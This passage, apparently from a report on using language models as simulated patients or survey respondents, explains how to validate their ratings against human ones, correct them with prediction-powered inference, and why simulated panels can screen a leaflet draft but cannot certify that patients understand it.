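A model can pass the test overall and still fail it for some groups. On ratings of how safe a chatbot's replies were, four models passed with all raters pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues also offer a version of the test that fails a model if it makes the ratings agree too well. That version suits simulated readers better, because they should disagree about as much as people do.

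The more combinations of model and prompt a hospital tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alternative annotator test to grading student answers. At least one combination passed for 87% of the 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations passed. The hospital should therefore retest its best prompt on new texts.

### Correcting many simulated ratings with a few human ones

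Even a biased model can help to estimate an average if people check some of its work. Suppose a health service wants to know how clear its leaflets are. A model playing patients rates 1,000 of them, with a mean of 4.2 out of 5. Patients then rate another 100, chosen at random from the same collection. Their mean is 3.5, and the model's mean for the same 100 is 4.1. The corrected mean is

4.2 + (3.5 − 4.1) = 3.6

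This method is called prediction-powered inference, after the 2023 paper *Prediction-Powered Inference* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. On the 100 leaflets that patients also rated, the model's mean rating was 0.6 too high, so the health service subtracts 0.6 from the model's mean for the 1,000 leaflets. The result is 3.6, slightly above the patients' mean of 3.5, because the model rated the 1,000 leaflets 0.1 higher on average than the 100. The 100 were probably a little less clear than the rest.

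The corrected mean can be unbiased even when the model is badly biased, but only if the two sets of leaflets represent the same population. If patients had rated only cardiology leaflets, subtracting 0.6 might be wrong for leaflets on other subjects.

Whether the method saves effort depends on the variance of the corrected mean. With n leaflets rated by both and N rated only by the model, it is approximately

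Var(model's ratings) / N + Var(people's ratings − model's ratings) / n

Without the model, the variance would be Var(people's ratings) / n. The model therefore helps only if the differences between the model's ratings and people's ratings vary clearly less than people's ratings do. A constant error in the model's ratings does no harm because it adds nothing to the variance.

An inaccurate model can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's ratings a weight, λ, which depends on how well they predict human ratings. In the example, the corrected mean becomes 3.5 + λ × (4.2 − 4.1). With λ at 1 it is 3.6, and with λ at 0 it is 3.5, the patients' mean.

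The table shows how many leaflets patients would have to rate to get the same precision without the model, assuming that the model's ratings vary as much as patients' do.

| Correlation between model and patients | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 333 | 379 |
| 0.7 | 143 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 129 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 109 |
| 0 | 48 | 100 |

If the model's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings, then with the best λ, combining them with 100 human ratings gives an estimate as precise as 180 human ratings alone. At a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent is only 109. A model that gives every leaflet the same score does not reduce the number of human ratings needed.

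A hospital with a single leaflet would have to average over patients instead of texts, with the model predicting each patient's answer from a profile. The saving would then depend on how well the model predicts differences between patients, and personas based on age and schooling leave out much of what makes patients differ.

### How much simulated survey respondents save

Researchers have tested simulated respondents in surveys, where a model predicts each person's answer. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on one question about diet and two about opinions. The four simulation methods missed the true mean by an average of 35% to 86% before correction. Correcting the estimates with 100 people's answers and a tuned parameter, λ, reduced the error to about 3% to 5%.

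The tuned correction relied mostly on people's answers, giving the model's answers an average weight (λ) of only 0.05 to 0.3. It had the same effect as collecting 1% to 7% more human answers on average, and 14% at best. Fixing λ at 1 had the same effect as discarding 32% to 43% of the human answers. In one test, correcting the overall mean reduced the error for six of seven subgroups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

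Krsteski and colleagues also looked at how to divide 1,000 human answers between training the model and correcting it. The error was lowest when 20% went to training and 80% to correction. The same answers can't serve both purposes, because a model's errors on its own training data are unusually small.

The savings were also small in Wei and Zhu (2026), *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, which covers 83 opinion and health questions from two large American surveys. Predictions from the best language models improved estimates of average answers by as much as surveying less than 3% more people would. For conventional statistical models trained on survey answers, the equivalent was about 7% to 12% more people. Language models may be more useful for new questions, which have no survey answers to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted individuals' ratings of their own health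 about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people.

Bang and colleagues instead asked 16 models to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer. They expressed each model's accuracy as the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate on average. The models matched samples of 6 to 23 people on 961 questions from older surveys, and samples of 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. If 60% of patients understand an instruction, a random sample of 23 will typically miss that figure by about 10 percentage points.

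Adding a model that is as informative as 23 respondents to a survey of 100 people gives the precision of a survey of 123, a much larger gain than Wei and Zhu found. But this approach relies on the model's average accuracy on past questions, whereas prediction-powered inference measures its error on the question being asked. The average can mislead, because half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of the questions it predicted worst.

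Asking several models doesn't solve this. On the older surveys, all 16 models together provided only as much information as 25 people. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

Giving the model real answers helped more. On weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's answers were as informative as those of 31 people when it had no real results, and as those of about 50 when its prompt included the real results for half of the survey's questions. A hospital could put patients' answers to some questions about a leaflet in the prompt and ask the model to predict their answers to the others. None of these three studies tested whether people understood a text, so the gain for leaflets is unknown.

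### Screening a draft and certifying it

Screening a draft means looking for obvious faults before patients see it, while certifying it means declaring that patients understand it. Hullman and colleagues make a similar distinction for behavioural research. They consider simulations useful for exploratory work, such as spotting tasks that participants may misunderstand. To confirm a result, they argue, researchers need human data and an explicit statistical correction, because showing that a model resembled people in earlier studies isn't enough.

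Suppose patients would misunderstand four of a leaflet's 20 passages. A simulated reader flags eight passages, including three of those four. Eight passages chosen at random would include only 1.6 of them on average, so the flags are useful. The editor checks five harmless passages unnecessarily, but the hospital can still find the fourth problem when it tests the leaflet on patients. If the hospital relies on the simulated reader and skips that test, it will print the leaflet with the fourth problem uncorrected, possibly in the passage about missed doses.

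To justify using the simulated reader for screening, the hospital only needs to show that it finds more real problems than a cheaper method would. To certify a leaflet, the hospital needs to know what share of patients understand it. Suppose it requires that at least 90% of patients know what to do about a missed dose. If exactly 90% knew, a random sample of 100 patients would give 96 or more correct answers only about 2% of the time, so 96 correct answers are good evidence that the leaflet meets the requirement.

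If 960 of 1,000 simulated patients answer correctly, the evidence is much weaker than the sample size suggests, because simulating more patients reduces chance variation but not the model's bias. If simulated patients usually score 14 percentage points too high, as in the earlier example, the true figure may be 82% rather than 96%.

Simulations can also show differences that don't appear in people. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human results were not significant. If a simulated panel prefers a new draft, that is therefore a reason to test the draft on patients, but weak evidence that they will understand it better.

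Even a good result from real patients may not hold for every group. The 96 correct answers could come from all 90 fluent readers of English in the sample and only six of the ten others. To certify the leaflet for people who aren't fluent, the hospital would need to recruit more of them. Ruling out a success rate below 90% at the usual 5% significance level takes at least 29 people, even if all of them answer correctly.
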